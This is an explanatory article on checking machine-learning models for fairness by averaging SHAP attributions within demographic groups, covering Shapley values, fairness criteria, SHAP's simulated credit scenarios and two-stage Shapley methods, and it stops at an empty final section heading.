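# Checking a model for fairness with group averages of SHAP values and Bayesian bootstrap intervals

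## What the check does and the ideas it rests on

SHAP, a family of methods for explaining a machine learning model's output, divides the model's prediction for each person into parts, one for each input feature, such as income or age. Averaging those parts within demographic groups shows which features account for a difference between the groups' average predictions. The Bayesian bootstrap randomly reweights the people in the data to put an interval around that difference. An auditor can use the two together to check a model for fairness without retraining it.

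The auditor starts with a table in which each row holds one person's features, their group and the model's prediction for them. The groups come from a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race or sex on which the auditor judges fairness. Often the table also holds the actual outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted. The auditor wants to know whether the model treats the groups differently and, if so, through which features.

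One of the groups is usually small. In *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of vendor-controlled early warning systems, the test set had only 42 people of unknown gender. A rate near 50% in a group of 42 has a standard error of almost 8 percentage points, so a sizeable gap between groups can arise by chance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites earlier work in which fairness estimates for minority subgroups had extremely high variance even though the full data set was large.

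### The Shapley value

SHAP divides up a prediction using a rule from cooperative game theory. When several players produce something of value together, the rule determines how much of it each player should get. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953, and *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as a central solution concept of the field.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates Shapley values with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. The value function *v* gives the profit *v*(*S*) for every possible set *S* of employees. If the employees arrive one at a time, each can be credited with the rise in profit when they arrive. This credit depends on the order of arrival, since a salesperson adds little before there is anything to sell. An employee's Shapley value is their average credit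 over every possible order.

For player *j* in a set *D* of *d* players, the formula is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what *j* adds when it joins the set *S*. The fraction is the share of all *d*! orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *j*, because the players before *j* can be arranged in |*S*|! ways and the players after *j* in (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! ways.

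Shapley found that no other rule satisfies all four of the following conditions, which Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, set out in this form:

- Efficiency: the players' values sum to the value of the whole team. (If the empty team has a value of its own, they sum to the difference.)
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every set get the same value.
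- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two other games, each player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in the two.

A fairness check relies most on efficiency, which guarantees that the attributions add up to the total being explained. Additivity matters when the auditor examines errors instead of predictions, because it makes the attributions of the residual (the actual outcome minus the prediction) equal to the attributions of the outcome minus those of the prediction.

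Researchers disagree about whether conditions for sharing out profits also suit the features of a model. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2024), in *Feature Importance*, question whether the axioms are relevant and point out that Shapley values do not remove the effects of correlation between features. They propose more statistically oriented axioms and recommend a modified version of LOCO, which judges a feature by how much worse the model predicts without it. Their objection applies more strongly to ranking features by importance than to splitting up a gap whose total is already known, but correlated features cause problems in both.

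### From players to features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. The players are now the features, and the thing they produce together is the model's prediction for one person. A feature's Shapley value in this game is its attribution: the part of that person's prediction that the method assigns to that feature. The attributions start from a base value, which is the average prediction, and lead to the person's own prediction:

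$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_d$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the prediction and φ₀ the base value. An attribution can be negative, when the feature pulls the prediction below the average.

Unlike a company with an employee missing, most models cannot run with a feature missing. A loan model that expects an income, for example, needs some number for it. SHAP therefore "removes" a feature by averaging. It keeps the person's own values for the features that are present, fills in the absent ones with values from other people, runs the model each time and averages the outputs. The data on these other people are called the reference data, or background data.

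To illustrate the full calculation, suppose a model predicts the risk of default from two yes/no features: a late payment in the past year and a short job history. It predicts 10% for people with neither, 40% for a late payment alone, 20% for a short job history alone and 60% for both. The reference data consist of four people: two with neither feature, one with only a late payment, and one with both. The applicant has both, so the model predicts 60%.

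The base value is the average prediction for the four reference people, (10 + 10 + 40 + 60) / 4 = 30. That leaves 30 percentage points to explain. To find the value of the late payment alone, we keep the applicant's late payment and borrow a job history from each reference person in turn. Three of them have a long history and one a short one, so the average is (40 + 40 + 40 + 60) / 4 = 45. For the short job history alone we borrow the payment records, two clean and two not, and get (20 + 20 + 60 + 60) / 4 = 40. Two features can join in two orders:

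| Order of joining | Late payment adds | Short job history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment, then job history | 45 − 30 = 15 | 60 − 45 = 15 |
| Job history, then late payment | 60 − 40 = 20 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Average (the attribution) | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The attributions sum to 30, and with the base value they make 60, the applicant's prediction.

Two of the four terms in the last average were predictions for someone with a short job history and no late payment, a combination that nobody in the reference data has. This way of removing features, called marginal, ignores any connection between the present and absent features. The conditional way fills in the absent features only from reference people who match the applicant on the present ones. Two people match on the late payment, so its value becomes (40 + 60) / 2 = 50. Only one matches on the short job history, so the value for that feature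 becomes 60. Working through the two orders again gives 10 points to the late payment and 20 to the job history. The larger attribution has moved from one feature to the other, although the applicant, the model and the total of 30 points are unchanged. The meaning of an attribution therefore depends on which value function the auditor chooses.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average. Because that average is hard to compute, they approximated it by treating the features as independent, which gives the marginal version. Chen and colleagues explain that marginal attributions describe what happens when someone changes the model's input numbers without changing the facts behind them, while conditional attributions spread credit over correlated features, including features the model does not use. A third option replaces absent features with the values of a single baseline person,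 but the choice of that person can be arbitrary and strongly affects the result.

Suppose a lender's model never receives the applicant's race. Under marginal removal, adding race to any set of features changes nothing, so by the dummy condition its attribution is exactly zero, even if postcode carries much of the same information. Conditional removal can give race a nonzero attribution. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that this is controversial but consider it essential in a fairness audit.

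The computation needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features, since *d* features form 2^*d* sets. Software avoids this by sampling or by using shortcuts for particular kinds of model. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution of feature *j* is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the average value, *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − E[*x*ⱼ]).

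### What counts as equal treatment

SHAP can divide up a gap between groups, but the auditor first has to decide which gap matters. Most of the common criteria compare rates from a confusion table, which sets the model's decisions against what actually happened. Take a lender that flags some applicants as high-risk. The numbers are again invented. Group A has 400 people:

| Group A | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
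|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Repaid | 25 | 275 | 300 |

Group B has 40:

| Group B | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Repaid | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. The lender flags 100 of 400 people in group A (25%) and 20 of 40 in group B (50%), so its decisions fail this test. When the model gives a score instead of a yes or no, you can compare the groups' average scores, as Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* suggests.

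Error-rate parity, also known as equalized odds, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the lender flags, and it is 75% in both groups. The false positive rate is the share of repayers whom the lender flags, and it is about 8% in group A (25 of 300) and 25% in group B (5 of 20). The lender fails this test too, although group B's rate is based on five flagged people and would be 15% with two fewer.

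Predictive parity requires that the same share of flagged people default in each group. That share is 75% in both groups (75 of 100 in group A and 15 of 20 in group B), so the lender passes. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) describes a stricter criterion, sufficiency, which also requires that equal shares of the people not flagged default. Those shares are 8% in group A and 25% in group B, so the lender fails again.

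Better engineering would not bring all these rates into line. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that within any group the rates obey an identity:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

FPR is the false positive rate, and *p* is the prevalence, the share of the group that defaults. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who default. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the model misses. In the example, PPV is 75% and FNR is 25% in both groups, so only the term *p*/(1 − *p*) differs. This term is 1/3 in group A, where a quarter of people default, and 1 in group B, where half do. The false positive rate in group B is therefore three times that in group A. When default rates differ between groups, an imperfect model with equal predictive values cannot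 also have equal error rates.

A similar result holds for scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that in each group about 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who don't have it. They proved that scores can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal outcome rates. Meeting the conditions approximately requires data close to one of those two cases. When outcome rates differ, even perfect prediction violates demographic parity. A lender that flagged every future defaulter and nobody else would flag 25% of group A and 50% of group B.

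### Where the method comes from and how it runs

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues trace the use of Shapley values to study unfairness to a 2020 proposal by Begley and colleagues. Mase and colleagues introduced the combination of group averages and the Bayesian bootstrap in 2021. They used cohort Shapley, a relative of SHAP that compares a person only with real people who match on the chosen features, which they had introduced in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019). They applied it to COMPAS, which scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, and extended the work in 2022 and 2023, adding an interval for a single defendant's attributions. An auditor who can run the model can do the same with SHAP. The SHAP documentation page *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* describes the averaging part of the procedure.

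To run the check, the auditor chooses the reference data and what to explain, such as the prediction or the residual. The software then computes an attribution for every person and every feature. A feature's group attribution is the signed average of its attributions over a group, and the attribution gap is the difference between two groups. The auditor recomputes the gap many times, each time with new random weights on the people, and takes the middle 95% of the results as a credible interval. If a group is small or there are many features to compare, the auditor needs to treat the interval with extra care before asking whether the gap is unfair.

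## Averaging individual attributions into a group difference

The attribution gaps of all the features add up to the gap between the groups' average predictions, as long as both groups share one set of reference data.

### The sum identity

Write φᵢⱼ for the attribution of feature *j* for person *i*, so that *f*(*x*ᵢ) equals φ₀ plus the sum of φᵢⱼ over all features. Now average this equation over the members of group A. The base value φ₀ is the same number for everyone, so averaging leaves it unchanged:

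$$\bar f_A = \phi_0 + \sum_j \bar\phi_{j,A}$$

Here *f̄*_A is the group's average model output and φ̄_{j,A} is its group attribution for feature *j*. Group B has an equation of the same form, and subtracting one from the other removes the base value:

$$\bar f_A - \bar f_B = \sum_j \left(\bar\phi_{j,A} - \bar\phi_{j,B}\right)$$

Each bracket on the right is the attribution gap of one feature. The derivation uses only efficiency, so it holds for any model and for both marginal and conditional removal. It also holds for weighted averages if the weights sum to one within each group, so the gaps still add up to the group difference each time the Bayesian bootstrap reweights the people.

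Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, reached the same total in a different way. They divided each person's prediction by that person's group's share of the data, negated the result for one of the two groups, and computed Shapley values for that quantity. The two groups' terms cancel in the base value, so the averaged Shapley values sum exactly to the demographic parity difference. Multiplying a game by a constant multiplies its Shapley values by the same constant, so each feature's share of the difference is again its attribution gap.

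The attribution gaps for all features add up to the model's overall gap between groups, so a gap removed from one feature will show up in others unless the overall gap shrinks too. Begley and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it with a penalty on the influence of sex. The attribution gap for sex fell to zero, but the demographic parity difference fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the gaps for marital status and relationship grew. The two models gave the same prediction for more than 98% of the test data. Someone who checked only the attribution for sex would have missed the remaining disparity.

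The identity fails when each group has its own reference data. There are then two base values, φ₀ᴬ and φ₀ᴮ, and they no longer cancel:

$$\sum_j \left(\bar\phi_{j,A} - \bar\phi_{j,B}\right) = (\bar f_A - \bar f_B) - (\phi_0^A - \phi_0^B)$$

If an auditor splits the table by group and runs the SHAP software on each group with that group as its own reference data, each base value is the group's own average prediction. The attribution gaps then sum to zero, however far apart the groups' average predictions are. The auditor can catch this mistake by comparing the sum of the gaps with the difference in average output.

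The identity also covers only averages. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter form of demographic parity, in which the whole distribution of predictions must be the same in both groups. It objects that comparing attributions one feature at a time can neither establish nor rule out parity in this sense. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats the objection. In one example from the 2023 paper, everyone in one group gets an output of 0, while people in the other get −1 or +1 equally often. The average predictions agree, and so do the attributions of each feature, but the distributions of predictions differ.

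### A linear example

Suppose a lender computes a score as 0.4 × income + 0.2 × tenure, where income is in tens of thousands and tenure is years in the current job. Group A has an average income of 5 and an average tenure of 2. Group B has averages of 3 and 4. The average scores are 2.4 and 2.0, so the gap to explain is 0.4.

The reference data contain equal numbers from both groups, with an average income of 4 and an average tenure of 3. With marginal removal, an attribution here is the coefficient times the distance from the reference average, so group A's group attribution for income is 0.4 × (5 − 4) = 0.4. The other values follow in the same way:

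| | Income | Tenure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group attribution in A | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Group attribution in B | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Attribution gap (A − B) | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Income puts group A ahead by 0.8, and tenure takes back half of that. In symbols, with *w* for a coefficient, *m* for a group mean and μ for the reference mean, the gap of one feature is

$$w(m_A - \mu) - w(m_B - \mu) = w(m_A - m_B)$$

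For a linear model, the attribution gap is the coefficient times the difference in group means. The reference mean cancels, so any shared reference data would give the same two gaps. If each group has its own reference data, μ equals *m*_A in one term and *m*_B in the other, and both gaps become zero.

The formula also shows that an attribution gap appears whenever the model uses a feature whose average differs between the groups. This happens even though the lender applies the same two coefficients to everybody, so two people with the same income and tenure get the same score whichever group they belong to. Whether the gap is unfair depends on why the averages differ and whether the lender should be using the feature.

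Something similar happens in more complicated models. *Explainable machine learning for health disparities*, a study of type 2 diabetes in the US research programme All of Us, averaged signed SHAP values by racial and ethnic group. Its models predicted the lowest risk for White participants and the highest for Black participants, matching the disparities in the data. The researchers noticed that the attributions tended to follow differences between groups in the variables themselves. For example, Hispanic participants were about 55 years old on average and White participants about 62.

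In a nonlinear model, however, equal means do not guarantee a gap of zero. For example, a model might add 10 percentage points to the predicted risk of anyone who uses more than 80% of their credit limit. If both groups use half their limit on average, but 20% of group A and 5% of group B are above the threshold, credit use has an attribution gap of 10 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.5 points. When features interact, the way the gap is divided between them can depend on the reference data, although their total gap cannot.

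### Signed and absolute averages

The averages so far have kept the plus and minus signs of the SHAP values. SHAP users often average the absolute values instead, to get a simple ranking of features by how strongly they influence the model.

Signed attributions can cancel when averaged within a group. If a feature raises the predictions of half the members and lowers those of the other half by the same amount, its group attribution is zero, even if it strongly affects every member's prediction.

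The gaps of different features can also cancel. Mougan and colleagues describe a model that simply adds two features. In one group the first feature averages 2 and the second −2, and in the other group it is the other way round. The predictions have exactly the same distribution in both groups. With shared reference data drawn equally from the two, the attribution gaps are +4 and −4. (Mougan and colleagues centre each feature on its own group's mean, which makes all the group attributions zero and leaves only a difference in the shape of the distributions.)

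Begley and colleagues added a correction to a model trained on the Adult dataset to bring it close to demographic parity. In the corrected model, the contributions of sex and relationship almost perfectly offset those of marital status and the other features.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that such a model is still discriminatory because people face different decision logic depending on their group. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues make the narrower point that equal overall results do not imply equal feature contributions. This point is safer because a model that adds two features uses the same logic for everyone, and the offsetting gaps come entirely from differences in the inputs.

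When absolute SHAP values are averaged, positive and negative contributions cannot cancel, but the averages don't add up to the gap in predictions or show direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, proved that a feature can be important without having an overall linear direction. Their example is a model with two independent features, one squared and one linear. If the squared feature is symmetric around zero, very high and very low values raise the output equally. With a large enough weight, it has the higher mean absolute SHAP value, yet the best-fitting straight line through its effect is flat.

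Subtracting one group's absolute average from the other's can be misleading. In the lender example, if everyone has exactly their group's average income, income adds 0.4 to every score in group A and subtracts 0.4 from every score in group B. The absolute average is 0.4 in both groups, so the difference is zero, even though the signed gap is 0.8.

*Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease* averaged absolute SHAP values within racial and ethnic groups and, for most of the top features, found no significant difference between non-Hispanic White patients and the other groups. It also compared the correlation between each feature's value and its SHAP value across groups, and again found no significant difference. The paper took both results as support for the fairness of the predictions, but neither test can show that the groups have the same average prediction.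 The lender's score could pass both tests. In a linear model, a feature correlates perfectly with its attribution in every group, whatever the group means are.

In a fairness check, the signed gap should come first because it accounts for the difference the auditor wants to explain. The absolute average is a useful second column. A feature with a small signed gap but a large absolute average should be examined more closely, because it may be raising some individuals' predictions and lowering others' by large amounts.

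### Log-odds or probability

Many classifiers compute log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and then convert them to a probability *p*. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 88% has log-odds of about 2, and 98% about 4. SHAP can explain either the log-odds or the probability. The sum identity holds for both, but the total is the gap between the groups' average log-odds or average probabilities, depending on which output SHAP explains.

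Averaging log-odds and then converting the result to a probability generally doesn't give the average probability. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the example of log-odds that are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, but the average of the two probabilities is 74%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

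Choosing to average log-odds or probabilities can even reverse the sign of a gap. Suppose half of group A has log-odds of 0 (a probability of 50%) and half has log-odds of 4 (98%), while everyone in group B has log-odds of 1.5 (82%). Group A has the higher average log-odds (2 against 1.5) but the lower average probability (74% against 82%). This happens because log-odds magnify differences between probabilities near 0% or 100%. A rise from 98% to 99.75% increases log-odds as much as a rise from 50% to 88%, so a few people with extreme predictions can dominate a group's average.

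Attributions for single features also change with the choice of output. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared explanations of the same model's log-odds, probability and yes/no decision. The three could differ in the base value, the most important feature, and even whether a feature pushed the output up or down. On the log-odds scale of a logistic regression with independent features, the rule from the linear example applies. On the probability scale, a feature's attribution also depends on the values of the other features and on how widely the features vary. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) found that rescaling a tree model's attributions from log-odds to probability also changed the order of the most important features.

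SHAP's default scale depends on the model and may not be the one the auditor wants. For a classifier built with XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, SHAP's tree explainer returns log-odds attributions unless the user asks for probabilities. The probability option works only with marginal removal, which SHAP calls interventional. The diabetes researchers highlighted their random forest partly because its SHAP values were already on the probability scale, which made them easier to interpret.

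A sensible rule is to explain the output that the fairness criterion compares. If the criterion compares average predicted risks, that output is the probability, and the gaps are in percentage points. If it compares approval rates, the auditor can explain the decision itself, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for denial, so that its average is the approval rate. However, Kumar and Chandran show that attributions of a yes/no decision jump at the cut-off, so two almost identical applicants can get very different attributions. Log-odds make sense when the lender uses the score itself or when the auditor wants to see the structure of an additive model, but few people know intuitively how large an average difference of 0.3 in log-odds is.

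### SHAP's credit simulation

SHAP's group difference plot function draws the attribution gaps as a bar chart. According to its documentation page, it takes a table of SHAP values, with a row for each person and a column for each feature, and a list of true/false values that assigns each person to the first or second group. A bar to the right means the feature raises the output more in the first group. If the user supplies the model's outputs instead of the SHAP values, the plot shows the total gap as a single bar.

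SHAP's developers simulated 10,000 loan applicants, about half of them women, to show what the plot looks like when the cause of a gap is known. Each applicant has four hidden qualities: income stability, income amount, spending restraint and consistency. The 40% of applicants with the lowest product of these four qualities default. The model's only inputs are job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments, which reflect the hidden qualities imperfectly.

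Sex plays no part in any of this, so the true outcomes are independent of it and any gap must come from an error. The developers trained an XGBoost classifier and explained its log-odds of default, using 100 randomly chosen applicants as shared reference data. They then introduced errors that affect only women:

| Scenario | Error or change | Women's average predicted risk, compared with men's | Features with a clear gap |
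|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | About the same | None |
| B | Women's income under-reported | Higher | Reported income |
| C | Women's late payments under-reported | Lower | Late payments |
| D | Women's defaults under-reported in the training data | About the same | None |
| E | As D, with a new feature correlated with sex | Lower | The new feature |
| F | As E, with women's job history also under-reported | About the same | The new feature (lowers risk), job history (raises it) |
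| G | As F, with sex as an input | Larger gap than in F | Sex (lowers risk), job history (raises it) |

Scenarios B and C are the simplest. In each, one feature contains an error, the total gap indicates that something is wrong, and the plot shows the correct feature and direction.

In scenario D the error is in the labels, the recorded outcomes from which the model learns, which mark about 30% of women as defaulters instead of 40%. This produces no gap, because none of the four features is related to sex and so the model cannot distinguish women from men. In scenario E the developers add a "brand X purchase score" that tends to be higher for women. The model learns that a high score goes with fewer recorded defaults, so the label error now lowers women's predicted risk. The plot assigns the gap to the purchase score, even though that score contains no measurement error. A bar therefore shows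 the feature through which a gap enters the predictions, but the original error may be elsewhere.

Scenario F best shows why an auditor should look beyond the total difference. The under-reported job history raises women's predicted risk, the label error lowers it, and the two effects roughly cancel. An auditor who compared only average predictions would find little difference, but the plot shows two clear bars in opposite directions. A woman who doesn't shop at brand X gets no offset, so the job history error leaves her with a worse credit score than she should have.

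In Scenario G, the developers try to separate label error from feature error by retraining the model with sex as an input. Sex captures the label error better than the purchase score, which is only a noisy stand-in for sex. The purchase score's entire gap moves to sex, while the gap for job history doesn't change. The developers conclude that the purchase score's gap came from biased labels and the job history gap from a biased feature. The larger total gap does no harm, because they use this model only for diagnosis.

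An auditor would find this harder to repeat on real data. It requires training a new model, so having the existing model's predictions is not enough. The conclusion also relies on knowing that men and women really default equally often. If women defaulted less for reasons that the other features did not capture, the model would assign that difference to sex, and the plot would look the same as it does with biased labels.

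The simulated model is also an easy case. Each of its 500 trees splits the data only once, so every tree uses a single feature and no features interact. Its log-odds are a sum of separate curves, one per feature, and each attribution gap is the difference between the groups' averages on one curve. With deeper trees, part of the gap would come from combinations of features, and SHAP would divide that part among the features involved.

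SHAP's developers warn about how to read scenario B. The plot shows that reported income raises women's predicted risk, and they know the cause is under-reporting because this is a simulation. If women really did earn less, reported income would also account for the gap, and nobody could tell the two situations apart from the plot alone. The remedies differ, since correcting a measurement error makes the lender's model more accurate and brings it closer to parity, but if the income difference is real, the lender has to decide how to treat a real difference in risk.

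Reliable records of who defaulted could help distinguish the two situations. If the lender's data understate women's incomes, women will default less often than the model predicts, whereas its predictions for women should be about right if their incomes really are lower and the model is otherwise sound.

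## Attributing error-rate gaps and comparing whole distributions

Attribution gaps averaged over everyone in each group split up the difference in average predictions, so they address only demographic parity. The lender from the confusion tables flags 25% of group A and 50% of group B, a gap of 25 percentage points. A quarter of group A defaults, compared with half of group B. If group B had group A's default rate and the lender's error rates for group B stayed the same, it would flag 37.5% of group B (0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 25%). The difference in default rates therefore accounts for 12.5 points of the gap, and the higher false positive rate in group B accounts for the other 12.5. Attributions averaged over everyone mix these two sources, so a feature can have a large attribution gap whether it correctly identifies future defaulters or wrongly flags reliable borrowers.

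### Gaps among people with the same outcome

If the auditor knows who defaulted, the simplest remedy is to average the attributions only over people with the same actual outcome. The sum identity holds for any two sets of people who share reference data, so it also holds for the repayers in groups A and B. If SHAP explains the lender's yes/no decision, the gaps among repayers sum to the difference in false positive rates, which is 8.3% − 25% = −16.7 points. The gaps among defaulters sum to zero because both groups have a true positive rate of 75%, although individual features may have gaps that offset each other.

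Begley and colleagues reach the same result by applying their reweighting of predictions only to people with the same outcome. They explain predicted probabilities, so their attributions add up to the gap in average predicted risk. That equals the gap in true positive rates only if the classifier decides at random, flagging someone with a 70% risk 70% of the time. If a lender uses a fixed cut-off, an auditor should explain the decision rather than the predicted probability. Mase, Owen and Seiler used cohort Shapley in a similar way to attribute residuals and false positives.

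Begley and colleagues also attribute accuracy to individual features, measuring it as the average probability the model assigns to the correct answer. In the Adult data, marital status contributed most to accuracy and also contributed heavily to the gap between men and women. They suggest comparing these two contributions when deciding whether a model may legitimately use a feature. However, dropping a feature that contributes a lot to accuracy may not reduce accuracy by that much, since a retrained model may get the same information from another feature.

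Restricting the average to certain people doesn't work for predictive parity, which requires the same share of flagged people to default in each group. Everyone the lender flags gets the same decision, coded as 1, so the attribution gaps among flagged people always sum to zero.

### The fairness metric as the value function

A more general approach uses the fairness metric as the value function. For each set of features, the auditor removes the other features, recomputes everyone's decisions and measures the gap in the chosen rate. The Shapley formula then divides the full gap among the features. With no features, the model makes the same decision for everyone and the gap in true positive rates is zero, so the features' shares sum to the observed gap.

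*Explaining contributions of features towards unfairness in classifiers* (Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method of this kind that accounts for the classifier's cut-off. According to Amri-Jouidel and colleagues, the method works with several fairness criteria and can, for instance, divide the gap in true positive rates between men and women among the features.

The result depends on how the auditor removes a feature. The auditor can fill in values from the reference data, as SHAP does, to explain the model that the lender already uses. Alternatively, the auditor can train a new model without the feature to learn how the gap would change if the lender had built its model from different features. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this second approach. It also criticizes dividing a disparity among features because doing so ignores possible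 causal relations between them. For example, if low income causes late payments, the Shapley formula still treats them as separate players.

### Two-stage Shapley values

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues apply the Shapley formula twice, first to the groups and then to the features. Their example uses the Census Income dataset, also called Adult, where the positive outcome is a high income. Their criterion is equal opportunity, the part of error-rate parity that requires equal true positive rates.

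In the first stage the players are men and women. The value of a set of groups is the true positive rate among its members divided by the rate of a random classifier, which is 0.5 here. The value of the empty set is zero. With only two players, the formula reduces to

$$\phi_{\text{men}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\text{both}) + v(\text{men}) - v(\text{women})\bigr]$$

The formula for women swaps the last two terms. Subtracting it from the formula for men leaves *v*(men) − *v*(women), so the two groups get equal values exactly when their true positive rates are equal.

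The two groups have a combined value of 1.61, with 1.047 for men and 0.565 for women. The difference is 0.482 (95% confidence interval 0.407 to 0.557). This difference is twice the gap in true positive rates because of the division by 0.5, so the gap is about 24 percentage points. The test data contain 2,862 high-earning men and 501 high-earning women, so the classifier must have identified about 84% of the men and 60% of the women.

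The paper attributes 65% of the improvement over a random classifier to men. This percentage is hard to interpret because the two values add up to 1.61, which includes the 1.00 that a random classifier would achieve, so the gap in percentage points is clearer.

The second stage splits each group's value among four features. For every set of features, the researchers train a classifier on those features alone and repeat the first stage. They then apply the Shapley formula to the results, this time with the features as players. A feature's contribution to the gap is its contribution to the men's value minus its contribution to the women's:

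| Feature | Men | Women | Difference (95% interval) | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | 0.430 (0.366 to 0.493) | 22 points |
| Years of education | 0.181 | 0.114 | 0.067 (−0.035 to 0.169) | 3 points |
| Weekly hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | 0.281 (0.217 to 0.344) | 14 points |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 (−0.439 to −0.152) | −15 points |
| Total | 1.047 | 0.565 | 0.482 (0.407 to 0.557) | 24 points |

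The paper's main discussion uses a different rule, the equal surplus value, which gives each feature the value it achieves alone plus an equal share of whatever remains. It needs only the single-feature classifiers and the full one, so computation grows linearly with the number of features instead of exponentially. Under this rule, age contributes 0.681 for men and −0.137 for women, and the interval for the difference is 0.707 to 0.928. The difference corresponds to about 41 percentage points, compared with 22 under the Shapley value, although the data and the total gap are the same. The choice of rule can therefore matter more than sampling error.

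To guard against this, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues use five rules and count a feature as a source of unfairness if at least three show a significant difference. Age, weekly hours and marital status meet this threshold. However, the rules are not independent, because one of them, the consensus value, is the average of the Shapley and equal surplus values.

Surprisingly, marital status narrows the gap here. Pelegrina and colleagues had identified it as a main source of the gender gap, and Begley and colleagues found that it widened the gap in average predictions in the Adult data. The results might differ because the studies measured different things, but an auditor who found such a reversal should look at the underlying rates before telling a lender to change how it uses the feature.

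The second stage describes a family of retrained classifiers, so its values do not show how an existing model uses age or marital status. An auditor who can query a vendor's model but cannot retrain it can complete only the first stage.

### The asymptotic test and the bootstrap

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues derive formulas for the uncertainty that hold when the test set is large. In the first stage, the division by 0.5 cancels out, leaving the standard test for comparing two proportions:

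$$Z = \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat p_2}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *p̂*₁ and *p̂*₂ are the true positive rates of the two groups, *p̂* is the rate for both groups combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of high earners in each group. In the census example, *Z* is about 12.6, far above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, since 1/501 is almost six times 1/2,862.

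In the second stage, each feature's contribution is a weighted sum of true positive rates from different classifiers. These rates are correlated because every classifier is tested on the same people. The formula estimates the correlation from how often two classifiers identify the same high earners. Dividing the difference in contributions by its standard error gives a test statistic for each feature. Both tests treat the trained classifiers as fixed, so they leave out uncertainty from training.

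The researchers compared the formulas with a stratified bootstrap. They drew 1,000 new test sets by sampling with replacement within each combination of group and actual outcome, and recomputed both stages each time. On 56 processor cores, the formulas took about 8 minutes for all five rules together. The bootstrap took 1 hour 18 minutes to 1 hour 39 minutes for each rule.

The paper reports that the two methods give closely matching intervals and the same conclusions, but its figures for the least squares prenucleolus, another of the five rules, do not match well:

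| Feature | Difference | Interval from the formula | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.409 | 0.340 to 0.479 | 0.379 to 0.439 |
| Years of education | 0.076 | −0.025 to 0.178 | 0.020 to 0.133 |
| Weekly hours | 0.288 | 0.219 to 0.357 | 0.259 to 0.319 |
| Marital status | −0.292 | −0.434 to −0.151 | −0.373 to −0.206 |

The bootstrap intervals are roughly half as wide as those from the formulas, and education is significant only with the bootstrap. Finding out which intervals are right would require a simulation with a known gap. Until that is done, the formulas' speed is a weak reason to prefer them.

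The researchers also applied a standard correction for error-rate parity to the classifier's decisions. The difference between the groups fell from 0.482 to 0.047, and no feature's contribution still differed significantly between them. But the overall value also fell, from 1.61 to 1.365. The true positive rate rose about 6 points for women, to 66%, and fell about 15 points for men, to 69%. An auditor who looked only at the gap would miss that most of the improvement came from identifying fewer high-earning men.

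### Comparing whole distributions

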